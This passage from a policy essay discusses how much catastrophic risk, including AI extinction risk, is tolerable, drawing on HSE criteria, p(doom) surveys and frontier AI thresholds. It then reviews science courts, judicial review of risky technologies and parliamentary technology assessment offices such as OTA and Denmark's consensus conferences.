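One way to extend this criterion to an event that kills everyone is to reduce the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths:

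(1 / 5,000) × (50 / 8,000,000,000) = 1.25 × 10^−12

That is 1.25 in a trillion a year. The average number of deaths stays the same, at one per century.

HSE meant the criterion only as a guide for judging accidents at industrial sites. Extending it by a factor of 160 million assumes that the same proportion holds at every scale. It also treats extinction as just a very large number of deaths, although extinction would also leave no survivors to rebuild and no later generations. The rule had limited force even for chemical plants. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where major accidents could happen, stated that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, meaning risks to society as a whole.

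The risk of extinction from natural hazards would also exceed the extrapolated limit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites an estimate that natural hazards alone leave humanity an expected lifespan of at least a few hundred thousand years, or even millions. A lifespan of a million years corresponds to a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year, which is 800,000 times the limit.

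If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. HSE's limit for individuals of 1 in 10,000 a year would then allow about a 1 per cent chance of extinction per century, which is 80 million times more than the other rule allows. British practice therefore sets no clear limit for extinction.

AI researchers' estimates of the risk are above both limits on most assumptions about timing. In 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. These are total probabilities with no end date, and they include outcomes in which people survive. If the whole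 5 per cent were a risk of extinction, spread evenly over 100 years, it would come to about 1 in 2,000 a year. That is five times the individual limit and about 400 million times the extrapolated one. Spread over 500 years, it would roughly meet the individual limit.

Several researchers distrust such estimates. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he had refused to take part in the survey because many questions were written from the viewpoint of people who expect disaster. He also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether researchers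 were concerned about the risk.

Even if the estimates were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be far above 1.25 in a trillion. But if they are more than about five times too high, the risk over a century would fall within the individual limit.

### Thresholds for frontier AI

Frontier AI companies mostly don't set limits of this kind. Instead they use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company promises to take further precautions. For example, it might promise tighter security once a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. In an April 2026 review of the companies' 2025 frameworks, Ziosi and colleagues object that ability is only one part of risk. A model that is good at finding security flaws is more dangerous with a billion users than with a few hundred vetted ones, and more dangerous if hospitals take a year rather than a week to repair their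 computers. Unless a company states how likely and how severe a harm it will accept, it is hard to tell how strong its precautions need to be.

Companies also respond to thresholds differently. Under Meta's framework, reaching one could stop a release or further development. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly used theirs to require stronger safeguards at each level.

Many companies consider only marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to a baseline, which may be what people can do without AI, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If each of ten successive models is 10 per cent riskier than the one before, each increase looks small, but the total risk rises to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10).

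Standards bodies have not set a numerical limit either. Under ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, each organisation sets its own criteria. The main AI standards were largely written before general-purpose models appeared. Under the European Union's more demanding code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should define what risk they will accept, leave a safety margin for mistakes in testing, and explain why they are going ahead with a release. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often left out the safety margin. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator decides how often a catastrophic accident may happen, and manufacturers have to comply.

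The standards encourage companies to consult the people their products affect, but the review found that methods for doing so were limited or little used. It cites proposals to let the public help set thresholds, for instance through panels of different interest groups.

The review lists unsolved problems without proposing solutions. Nobody has settled how to tie thresholds to actual harm or make different companies' decisions comparable. It is also unclear how to add up unlike risks, such as cyberattacks and discrimination, or whether a single unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable. Outsiders know little about how companies decide to use a model internally, although the most advanced systems are often used internally first.

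### The price of a chance of extinction

Growiec and Prettner try to calculate a limit from what people would gain from AI that outperforms humans at all economically valuable work. They ask how high "P(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, could be before an imaginary planner acting for everyone would reject such AI. In their main example, consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year without this AI. With it, AI systems take over the important decisions, and either consumption grows by 30 per cent a year or everyone dies at once. The planner discounts future well-being by 3 per cent a year.

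Let *W*₀ be total well-being without the AI and *W*₁ total well-being if the AI works as hoped. A gamble with a chance *p* of extinction is worth (1 − *p*) × *W*₁, so the planner accepts it if *p* is at most 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁.

The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion:

| Risk aversion | What extra consumption does for well-being | Highest tolerable chance of extinction |
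|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Raises it without limit, and quickly | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | Adds the same amount with each doubling | 45% |
| 1.5 | Brings it closer to a ceiling | 0.28% |
| 2 | Brings it closer to a ceiling, faster | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of 1.5, because most studies of individual behaviour suggest a value above 1. At 1.5, people in the model already have more than 99 per cent of the well-being that any amount of consumption could bring, so growth can add little to offset the risk of losing everything to extinction. Raising the growth rate from 30 to 40 per cent increases the tolerable risk only to 0.30 per cent.

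People are so close to the ceiling because the model measures consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which seems far too high. At 100 times the minimum, the same formula gives a tolerable risk of about 6 per cent, slightly above the median estimate in the 2023 survey. The figure of 0.28 per cent therefore depends too heavily on the assumed level of consumption to be used as a limit.

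Their argument for spending more on safety is more robust. Even with a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. At 100 times the minimum, the planner would still give up about 77 per cent.

The model leaves out lives that AI might save by curing diseases, which would make the gamble more attractive, and deaths from accidents and deliberate misuse, which would make it less attractive. Growiec and Prettner also note that a few political leaders and company heads will probably make the real decision, and that they may be much more willing to gamble than the average person.

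### Whose idea of a catastrophe?

Researchers and the public disagree more about AI's benefits than about its dangers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 4,260 AI researchers around the world with surveys of the British public. Only 9 per cent of the researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the public. More than a third of the public expected no positive effect on people's lives, as did fewer than 1 per cent of the researchers. Yet both groups most often chose the same three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

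When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most, about 3 per cent named existential risk and 0.1 per cent named the lack of public involvement. Someone can think extinction possible and still worry more about fraud or unemployment, so this is consistent with the median estimate of 5 per cent. The comparison with the public surveys is dated and rough, because those surveys are from 2023, the researchers answered in mid-2024, and fewer than 8 per cent of the researchers invited replied.

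Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction and Kestin raised counterarguments. The median estimate of the risk rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The audience had chosen to attend, so the figures are weak evidence about the wider public.

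None of these surveys reports a question about what chance of disaster people would accept in return for AI's benefits. Fischhoff and colleagues asked that kind of question about older technologies.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a small, unrepresentative group had defined what counts as a catastrophe for humanity. Influential researchers defined existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, and many believed this potential lay in advanced technology and vast numbers of future people. On that view, a contented world that permanently gave up advanced technology might count as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from such beliefs and more people to help decide which risks humanity takes.

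Defenders of the field reply that people can fear extinction without holding all of these beliefs. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only the interests of people alive today, already justifies much more spending on prevention. They add that democratic governments should not impose extreme sacrifices on their citizens for the sake of the distant future. Their argument is a good answer to the claim that concern about extinction depends on unusual values. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about who makes the judgements, because the calculation still needs a probability of disaster, which they take partly from the philosopher Toby Ord, one of the researchers Cremer and Kemp criticise.

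## Can a court or an expert tribunal settle a dispute about risk?

Comparing a technology's dangers with its benefits requires an estimate of the dangers, and experts often disagree on that estimate. Governments usually respond by appointing a committee of scientists. In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed that they hold something like a trial instead.

### The science court

Kantrowitz distrusted advisory committees because their members often arrived with their minds made up and did not answer to the public. He wanted scientists to settle the factual part of a decision separately from the moral and political part, according to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010). He proposed that nobody be both advocate and judge, and that the judges publish their findings. In 1975 he added cross-examination so that each side could expose weak points in the other's case.

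Allan Mazur had separately proposed much the same procedure. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, recalls that the name, which a journalist coined, did harm because it made people think of Galileo. President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force, with Kantrowitz as chairman and Mazur as a member, to work out the details. Its interim report, *Science Court Experiment* (1976), proposed a procedure with roughly these steps:

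1. The organisers choose a policy dispute that depends partly on science, and find money for a hearing.
2. Groups on each side apply to present the case, and the organisers choose among them much as an agency chooses a contractor.
3. The organisers appoint judges from neighbouring fields, who can follow the argument but have not worked on the question. A referee, who is a scientist with a legal adviser, keeps order.
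4. The advocates turn the dispute into factual claims. "Should we build this power line?" might become "Do electric fields of this strength harm people who live nearby?" Each side accepts or challenges the other's claims.
5. The advocates cross-examine each other in public on the challenged claims.
6. The judges publish the claims that both sides accept, their findings on the others, and a list of those that nobody can settle on the present evidence. They may suggest further research but give no advice on policy.

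The task force hoped to give politicians a sound technical basis for decisions that could not wait, but it had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth" (quoted in Field, 2000, *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*).

About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976, and the leaders of 28 scientific organisations later endorsed a trial of it. But Ford lost the election that November, and Jimmy Carter's administration had other priorities. Kantrowitz thought politicians did not want to create an institution they might be unable to control.

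### A power line in Minnesota

The best-known attempt to hold a science court came in Minnesota, where two electricity companies planned a 172-mile high-voltage line across the west of the state. *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, a 1978 Physics Today news report that also covered the power line, describes how federal agencies would not let the line follow the interstate highways, where they thought it would be unsightly, and state agencies kept it out of wildlife areas, so the companies ran it diagonally across farmers' fields. The farmers fought it at government hearings and in the courts, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy*.

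Governor Rudy Perpich's staff sorted the farmers' complaints by subject and wanted the courts to handle compensation and the legislature to consider whether the companies had followed the rules for choosing a route. In March 1977 Perpich proposed a science court for the remaining subject, health and safety. The companies agreed to that scope. The farmers wanted the hearing to cover also whether Minnesota needed the line, where else it could go and whether the companies should be able to take land without the owners' consent. They also wanted the governor, whom voters could remove, to be the judge. Perpich rejected both requests in the spring of 1978, and the hearing never took place.

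Barry Casper, a physicist at a Minnesota college, and the political scientist Paul Wellstone interviewed protesters and concluded that health had never been their main grievance. The farmers objected to "the sacrifice of their land without their consent" for a need they doubted. They talked about health partly because official procedures gave them a hearing on that subject. An aide to Perpich insisted that health and safety was by far the biggest issue. Both accounts could be true, since people tend to raise the complaints that officials are prepared to hear. Casper was not neutral. He later ran for lieutenant governor on the issue, and his ticket won 20 per cent of the vote in a primary against Perpich.

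A similar procedure had worked in 1977, when the US government's energy researchers compared eleven designs for fusion reactors. Advocates defended each design, critics attacked it and a panel scored it. James Decker, who chaired the organising committee, noticed that the participants behaved more like scientists than lawyers, and that some critics changed their minds when they heard good evidence. Kantrowitz attributed the difference to the energy department's power to impose the procedure, which the governor lacked. It must also have helped that nobody stood to lose land. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, concluded that a science court could help with narrow regulatory questions on which scientists disagree, but not once the dispute had spread to the public.

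### Which question, and how much proof?

Casper argued in 1976 that nobody can choose the important questions without making political judgements. If a science court had found the power line harmless, the farmers would have appeared to lose, even though by his account safety was not their main argument. Kantrowitz replied that a wider forum could debate the need for the line and land rights, as long as the science court dealt only with the facts. Somebody would still have to decide which facts matter. Field (1995), in *Which Scientist Do You Believe?*, reports a suggestion by the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette that the people affected should help frame the question, which is close to what the farmers had asked for.

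The answer also depends on how much proof the judges demand. Cranor (1993), in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, takes the example of chemicals that may cause cancer. Researchers are most anxious to avoid announcing an effect that does not exist. By convention, they accept a result only if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 per cent of the time. Cranor compares this to proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial, whereas someone suing for damages normally has to show only that a claim is more likely true than false. (The comparison is loose, because the 5 per cent is not the probability that the result is wrong.)

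A panel of scientists could therefore correctly report that nobody has proved a chemical causes cancer in people, even though a regulator has good reason to restrict it. Many laws allow a chemical to be sold until an agency shows it is dangerous, so the report would help the manufacturer. Kantrowitz wanted the findings to have "presumptive validity", which would make the report harder to dispute. The panel could instead describe the evidence without giving a verdict, but Cranor doubts that non-specialists would understand the result.

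Cranor's objection is stronger than the general claim that facts and values are inseparable, because it identifies a choice the judges cannot avoid, which is how much proof to require. A legislature could make much of that choice for them by stating a standard in advance.

### Argue or negotiate?

Cross-examination can be slow. Field mentions an American hearing on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5 or 90 per cent peanuts, which lasted over ten years and produced more than 7,700 pages of transcript. Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, makes the more serious complaint that adversarial hearings push experts further apart when the evidence is thin and the stakes are high. In those cases, each side's experts can always find questionable assumptions in the other's work, and the hearing rewards them for doing so.

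One of her examples is Alar, a growth-regulating chemical that fruit growers used. Staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that it posed a significant cancer risk. The agency's outside panel, which acted much like a bench of judges, ruled that all the animal studies were flawed. The agency felt it had to ask the manufacturer for new tests, which appeared to confirm the danger. An environmental group published its own estimate, based partly on studies the panel had rejected, and the public trusted the group more than the agency. The manufacturer withdrew the product.

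The same agency did better with ozone. During its review of air quality limits in the late 1970s, it argued with its scientific advisers over which questions they should answer. In the next review it consulted them at least twice and let them discuss borderline matters, such as what counts as harm to health, and they ended up supporting its approach. Jasanoff acknowledges that the agency had also improved its methods in the meantime, so negotiation may not be the only reason for the better result. Four hand-picked cases (the others concerned a sweetener and a food preservative) cannot show which procedure works better in general. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, because a friendly committee can agree on a mistake.

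The dispute over the sweetener aspartame is probably the closest the United States has come to a real science court. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a procedure called a Public Board of Inquiry, in which three scientists hear evidence from other scientists. The parties to the dispute recommend candidates for two of the three seats. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, reported in *Statement #11* (1985) that the FDA had used the procedure twice, for aspartame in 1980 and for the contraceptive Depo-Provera in 1983. The aspartame board wanted more tests to find out whether the sweetener caused brain tumours. The FDA overruled the board and approved aspartame for some uses without waiting for those tests.

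ACUS blamed much of the cost and delay on poor management, such as appointing the chairperson too late, and encouraged other agencies to try the idea. The rules, *Public Hearing Before a Public Board of Inquiry* (eCFR, 1979), were still in the federal code in July 2026.

### What the small trials found

Supporters of the science court answered these objections modestly. In *The Proposed "Science Court"*, Martin (1977) wrote that a finding would stand only until new evidence appeared, and that an experiment was worthwhile if only to see how the court performed. The full national experiment never happened, but Kantrowitz and Mazur ran several small trials at universities.

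In one of these trials, Mazur acted as referee between scientists who disagreed about the health effects of high-voltage lines. The two sides had testified at the same hearings for years without discussing their differences directly. Two scientists who thought the lines dangerous gave Mazur a list of factual claims, which their opponents called vague and untestable. The two scientists rewrote the list, and their opponents found it much clearer. By the end of this and the other trials, the experts disagreed about far less than anyone had expected.

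Mazur concluded from this that judges would have had nothing to decide, because the few claims still in dispute were always ones that nobody could settle with the available data. He would now leave out the judges and keep only a referee, who would help the two sides list what they agree and disagree about. Judges also could not certify that something is harmless. As Mazur noted in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* (1981), they would need evidence that it had no effect on any conceivable illness.

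Mazur also thought the trials had shown that separating facts from policy is easy in practice. They do show that opponents can agree on a list of factual questions, but they don't answer Cranor's objection about how much proof is enough, and the university participants didn't stand to lose their land. Mazur himself noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be pushed into one. A referee without the power to compel attendance would often have trouble getting both sides to take part.

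### Citizens as the jury

The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk accepts the objection that scientists cannot discuss the facts separately from the decision. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, she proposes a court that decides a policy question, such as whether a pandemic lockdown should be strict or looser. Scientists would defend each option and question one another in public. A jury of citizens, chosen by lot, would then recommend one of the two options to the government.

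Pamuk hopes open disagreement would protect trust in science. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, American health officials all told the public that masks did not help, although scientists were debating the evidence among themselves. When the officials reversed their advice in April 2020, many people did not believe them. Pamuk argues that people who watch scientists disagree also learn the limits of the disagreement. For example, they would have heard scientists dispute the evidence on masks, but they would not have heard any of them claim that vaccines were hugely dangerous.

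Pamuk's design deals with Kantrowitz's hardest problem by giving the value judgements to jurors, who have as much right as anyone to make them. It leaves Casper's problem unsolved, because somebody still chooses the two options. In Minnesota, a choice between two routes for the line would have excluded the farmers who wanted no line. Pamuk concedes that the jurors would need a better grasp of science than many people have now, though not a doctorate.

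### What ordinary courts review

Ordinary courts often deal with disputed science. If the hospital sued the AI company after a break-in, it would normally have to show that the company's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. An American federal judge would first decide whether the jury could hear each expert. Until 1993, federal judges usually asked whether scientists in the field generally accepted the expert's method. That year, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the Supreme Court told them to judge the method's reliability themselves, considering factors such as its error rate and whether other scientists had reviewed it. Jurs thinks this is too much to expect of judges without scientific training and proposes a specialist federal court for the hardest cases.

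Before any harm has happened, people more often sue the agency that allowed the technology. As Jasanoff describes it, judges then ask whether the agency considered all the relevant data and whether its conclusions follow from them, rather than deciding whether the technology is safe.

*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) shows what such a case can achieve. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had approved a field test in California of bacteria engineered to protect crops from frost. The natural bacteria carry a protein that helps frost form on leaves. Researchers at the University of California had removed the gene for this protein and hoped the altered bacteria would crowd out the natural ones. The activist Jeremy Rifkin and his foundation sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of their major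 decisions.

A district judge stopped the test in 1984, and the appeals court in Washington agreed the next year. The appeals court found that NIH had not properly considered whether the bacteria might spread beyond the field, and ordered it to do so before the test could go ahead. It did not find the bacteria dangerous, and it lifted the district judge's broader ban on approving other releases. Researchers sprayed the first altered bacteria outdoors in 1987, after a different agency had reviewed the tests. The lawsuit delayed the test and led to a better assessment, but left the decision about the risk to officials.

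### Black holes at CERN

In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. They feared that it could create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. The judge dismissed the case because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the project, so American environmental law did not apply. In 2010 an appeals court ruled that Wagner had no right to sue over a fear it considered speculative. Germany's Constitutional Court engaged somewhat more with the physics when it rejected a similar complaint that year. It said the complainant had not explained coherently how the disaster would happen, and the size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from doing so.

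None of these courts weighed the risk itself. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Johnson asked how a judge could do it. Multiplying the probability by the loss doesn't help if losing the whole world counts as an infinite loss, because then any chance above zero would justify stopping any experiment. But a judge who trusts the experts may never stop anything, since most people who understand a new collider have an interest in using it. American judges also normally grant an emergency order only when serious harm is likely, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything would not qualify.

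Johnson suggested that judges examine how the safety assessment could be wrong. They can ask whether its theory is well established, whether anyone independent has checked the calculations, and whether the authors' careers or friendships depend on the project. In the collider case, physicists had kept concluding that colliders were safe, but their reasons had changed. They first argued that colliders could not make black holes. When new theories suggested they might, a 2003 report for CERN relied on the prediction that such black holes would evaporate. In 2008 physicists added an argument that did not depend on evaporation, which was that cosmic rays have been hitting dense stars for a very long time without destroying them.

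The Oxford researchers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg put a related point into numbers in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). An estimate of risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so:

chance of disaster = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance the argument is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but one in 1,000 such reports contains a mistake that invalidates its estimate. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 when the estimate is invalid, the total risk is about one in 10 million, or 100 times the reported figure. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths rises from 8 to about 800.

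Judges cannot know these figures exactly, but they are experienced at judging whether a witness is careful and independent. Johnson's approach therefore suits their skills, and it would also work for an AI company's safety report. However, it does not establish how much risk is too much, and British practice, for example, sets no clear limit for extinction risk.

### How far judges defer to agencies

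An agency's power to control a technology depends partly on who interprets the law it applies. Under the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision of 1984, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. They may give weight to the agency's view, and they must respect any discretion the law clearly gives the agency.

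*Loper Bright* changed much less about questions of fact. Suppose a law lets a regulator restrict AI models that seriously endanger "critical infrastructure". A judge would now decide independently whether a hospital counts as critical infrastructure, but would still accept the regulator's estimate of how many computer break-ins the model will cause if the evidence reasonably supported it. The Supreme Court said in a 1983 nuclear waste case that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In 1980, in a case about workplace benzene, it had allowed regulators to use cautious assumptions about cancer as long as reputable scientists supported them.

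Cases like *Heckler* have also become harder to win. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how much detail an environmental study needs. An agency that ignored an obvious danger could still lose, but one that examined it briefly and gave reasons would probably win.

A judge can be much firmer when the legislature has already chosen the limit. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the FDA wanted to permit certain cosmetic colourings because a scientific panel had confirmed that their cancer risk was negligible. The court ruled that the panel's opinion made no difference, because Congress had banned any colouring that causes cancer in animals. That limit was very strict, and perhaps unwise, but the judges did not have to invent it. If no law limits the danger an AI model may pose to a hospital, a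 judge who hears the patients' case before the release has no limit to enforce.

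## How does technology assessment work, and how does it bring the public in?

Before legislators can limit a technology's dangers by law, they need some idea of what the technology will do. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, for use in public decisions. In the case of the AI model, assessors would estimate how many break-ins to expect, work out who would pay for them, and compare the laws that might help. The United States Congress passed a law in 1972 to create an office for such studies, and European parliaments later set up their own. Some of these offices, most famously Denmark's, also asked ordinary people for their views.

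### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Members of Congress had long complained that they depended on the president's agencies for technical advice, even when deciding whether to fund those agencies' projects. In the 1972 debate, Representative Chuck Mosher said that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) describes how Congress designed its own source of advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

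A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed OTA. The chair alternated between the two houses every two years. The board appointed the director, who sat on it without a vote. A council made up of ten outside experts and the heads of two other congressional agencies advised the board.

A study by the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually began at the request of a congressional committee chair, though OTA's board or director could also start one. Staff then assembled an advisory panel of experts and interested groups, such as companies and environmental organisations, who often disagreed with one another. Staff and contractors wrote the report, and outside reviewers checked the draft. The final version described Congress's options and the probable consequences of each, but did not recommend any option.

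Both parties took several years to trust this process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) recounts that by 1977 OTA's first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and board members had their own aides working inside the office. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and OTA refused. By 1988 a news agency had described it in a headline as a "nonpartisan player".

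Even without recommendations, the reports were not neutral. Richard Sclove points out in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010) that somebody still had to decide which effects and options deserved attention. If a report on the AI model discussed insurance and faster repairs but not delaying the release, few readers would think of a delay. Barry Casper had made the same objection to the science court.

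Sclove, who has long campaigned for public participation in technology policy, finds other faults. OTA usually examined one kind of technology at a time. Of its 41 studies and reports in 1994, only one examined in any depth how different kinds interact. OTA consulted organised groups, but had no way to find out what a cross-section of the public would think after hearing the evidence. Its studies typically took two years, which some members of Congress considered too slow.

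### Why Congress closed it

In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress that had promised to shrink the government stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), whose budget that year was $21.3 million. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) collects several explanations. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked there, wrote at the time that OTA was small and received little attention in the rush to cut spending. He has since added that its work on missile defence had made it a political target. Two journalists reported that Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, despised it because its reports had cast doubt on some conservative ideas. But Charles Grassley, a Republican senator on its board, defended it as a source of advice with no stake in the programmes it studied.

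The Federation of American Scientists attributes OTA's closure to a lack of demand, since too few members of Congress had used it. This fits the other explanations. OTA worked mainly for committee chairs, so most members lost little when it closed, and Democrats had just lost those posts in the 1994 election. Its even-handed reports had earned it respect but few allies who would fight for its budget.

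OTA could claim to have paid for itself. Sclove reports that, by OTA's own account, one of its studies helped the government save more than $500 million, enough to run the office for about 16 years. But one large success is weak evidence of the value of a typical study.

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA. It could reopen the office by voting it money and appointing a new board.

### What Congress has now

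Congress gave some of OTA's work to its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, the year it set up a dedicated science and technology team. By September 2025 the team had published nearly 40 more, or about six a year, compared with OTA's 20 to 30. The team also writes two-page briefings for members of Congress who have little time. GAO says its full assessments offer policy options, as OTA's did.

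On paper, the team is less secure than OTA was, because no law requires GAO to have it. In 2025 a House spending bill would have cut GAO's budget by about half, and GAO's head warned that he would have to reduce the agency's scientific work. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), proposed in July 2026 by the congressional commission on biotechnology, would secure the team's place for ten years, with $13.4 million a year. The commission was still looking for members of Congress to introduce the bill. A companion draft, NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create an adviser to direct members' questions to the right experts.

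Others want OTA itself back, and on 29 October 2026 four Democrats and one Republican introduced a bill to revive it as the Congressional Office of Technology. The sponsors cite AI, fusion energy and biotechnology as fields in which Congress needs independent advice (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create*, 2026). Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, and that scientists on leave from universities or companies could work there for up to a year. Congress had only about two months left to pass the bill, and similar bills had failed in earlier sessions.

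The two-week deadline addresses the complaint that OTA was slow, and more members might use an office that replies quickly. But two weeks is only long enough to summarise what experts already know, and too short for a study like OTA's. The bill also provides no money. Supporters most recently requested $6 million, less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget, adjusted for inflation.

### Parliamentary offices in Europe

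By 2010 a dozen European countries and the European Parliament had technology assessment offices, organised in quite different ways. In France, members of parliament write the reports themselves, with help from scientists. Germany's parliament pays a research institute to run its office. Britain's office is best known for short briefings by its own staff. The Dutch and Danish offices also worked to encourage public debate.

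Sclove treats the period after 1995 as a natural experiment, because Europe kept its technology assessment offices while the United States closed its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). He credits the European offices with contributing to stricter control of chemicals and a more cautious approach to genetically modified food. But Europe and the United States also differed in their courts, farming industries and recent food scandals, so the comparison cannot show how much the offices contributed.

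### A consensus conference, step by step

The Danish parliament founded the Danish Board of Technology in the mid-1980s, during public disputes about biotechnology and computers. Its best-known method is the consensus conference, a citizens' panel that questions experts in public and writes a joint report. Sclove and Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, describe these steps:

1. **The topic.** The Board chooses a disputed subject that parliament will soon discuss. It should be broader than the toxicity of one chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. A planning committee with varied backgrounds oversees the project.
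2. **The panel.** The Board advertises in newspapers or writes to about 2,000 people at random. Between 100 and 200 usually reply with a letter about themselves. From these the Board picks 14 to 16 people of different ages, occupations and education who have no special knowledge of the subject.
3. **The first weekend.** The panel discusses a background paper with a neutral facilitator and begins to write its own questions.
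4. **The second weekend.** The panel reads more, settles its questions and helps choose the experts from a list of suggestions. The experts may include representatives of industry, trade unions and environmental groups.
5. **The public hearing.** The conference itself lasts four days and takes place in the parliament building. On the first day each expert speaks for 20 to 30 minutes and takes questions. On the second day the panel cross-examines them, and then they leave.
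6. **The report.** The panel writes 15 to 30 pages over the rest of the second day and the third, recording the points on which it could not agree. On the last day the experts may correct plain factual mistakes but may not comment on the conclusions.
7. **Delivery.** The panel presents the report to journalists and members of parliament. The Board then publicises it, sometimes through local meetings. It subsidised more than 600 local debates on biotechnology in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

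The report is advisory. The panel is not a representative sample, since only people willing to write a letter and give up several weekends can join. If 100 to 200 people answer 2,000 invitations, at least 90% of those invited do not reply.

The panel writes its own questions, which is the main advantage over the science court, where the organisers and the two sides' advocates controlled the agenda. In Minnesota, such a panel could have asked whether the state needed the power line at all. But the Board still chooses the general subject, so a panel on power line safety might feel that this question went beyond its task.

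### What came of the conferences

The first conference, held in Denmark in 1987, covered gene technology in industry and farming. Parliament later excluded genetically modified animals from the government's first biotechnology research programme. Sclove counts this as one of the method's successes, along with limits on food irradiation and on genetic screening by employers and insurers. But Denmark had already passed a strict law on genetic engineering in 1986, so many politicians may have been cautious before they heard from the panel.

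Later reports were rarely for or against a technology as a whole. In 1992, a panel on genetically engineered animals feared that patents would encourage people to treat animals as objects. It also worried that engineered animals might displace other species in the wild, but saw no great ecological danger in engineered cows in a fenced field. Novo Nordisk, a Danish biotechnology company, reconsidered its research plans after a panel condemned engineering animals to withstand factory farming but supported genetic engineering to treat incurable diseases.

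In March 1999, Denmark, Canada and Australia each happened to hold a consensus conference on genetically modified food. All three small panels of volunteers wanted better labelling, which makes it less likely that the demand reflected only the Danish organisers' influence or the views of the 14 or so people they picked.

In *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, however, Horst and Irwin (2010) found it very hard to identify recommendations that had gone directly into Danish policy, although they accept that the Board had wider influence. The 1987 case is probably the best candidate for a direct effect, but nobody can tell what parliament would have done without the panel.

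The effect on the public is also unclear. By 1995 about 35 per cent of Danes had heard of consensus conferences. A 1991 European Commission study found that Danes were more likely than other Europeans to understand and support their country's biotechnology policies. Sclove attributes the support partly to the conferences and local debates, but the policies were also unusually cautious, which may explain their popularity just as well.

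### Experts and lay people in the same room

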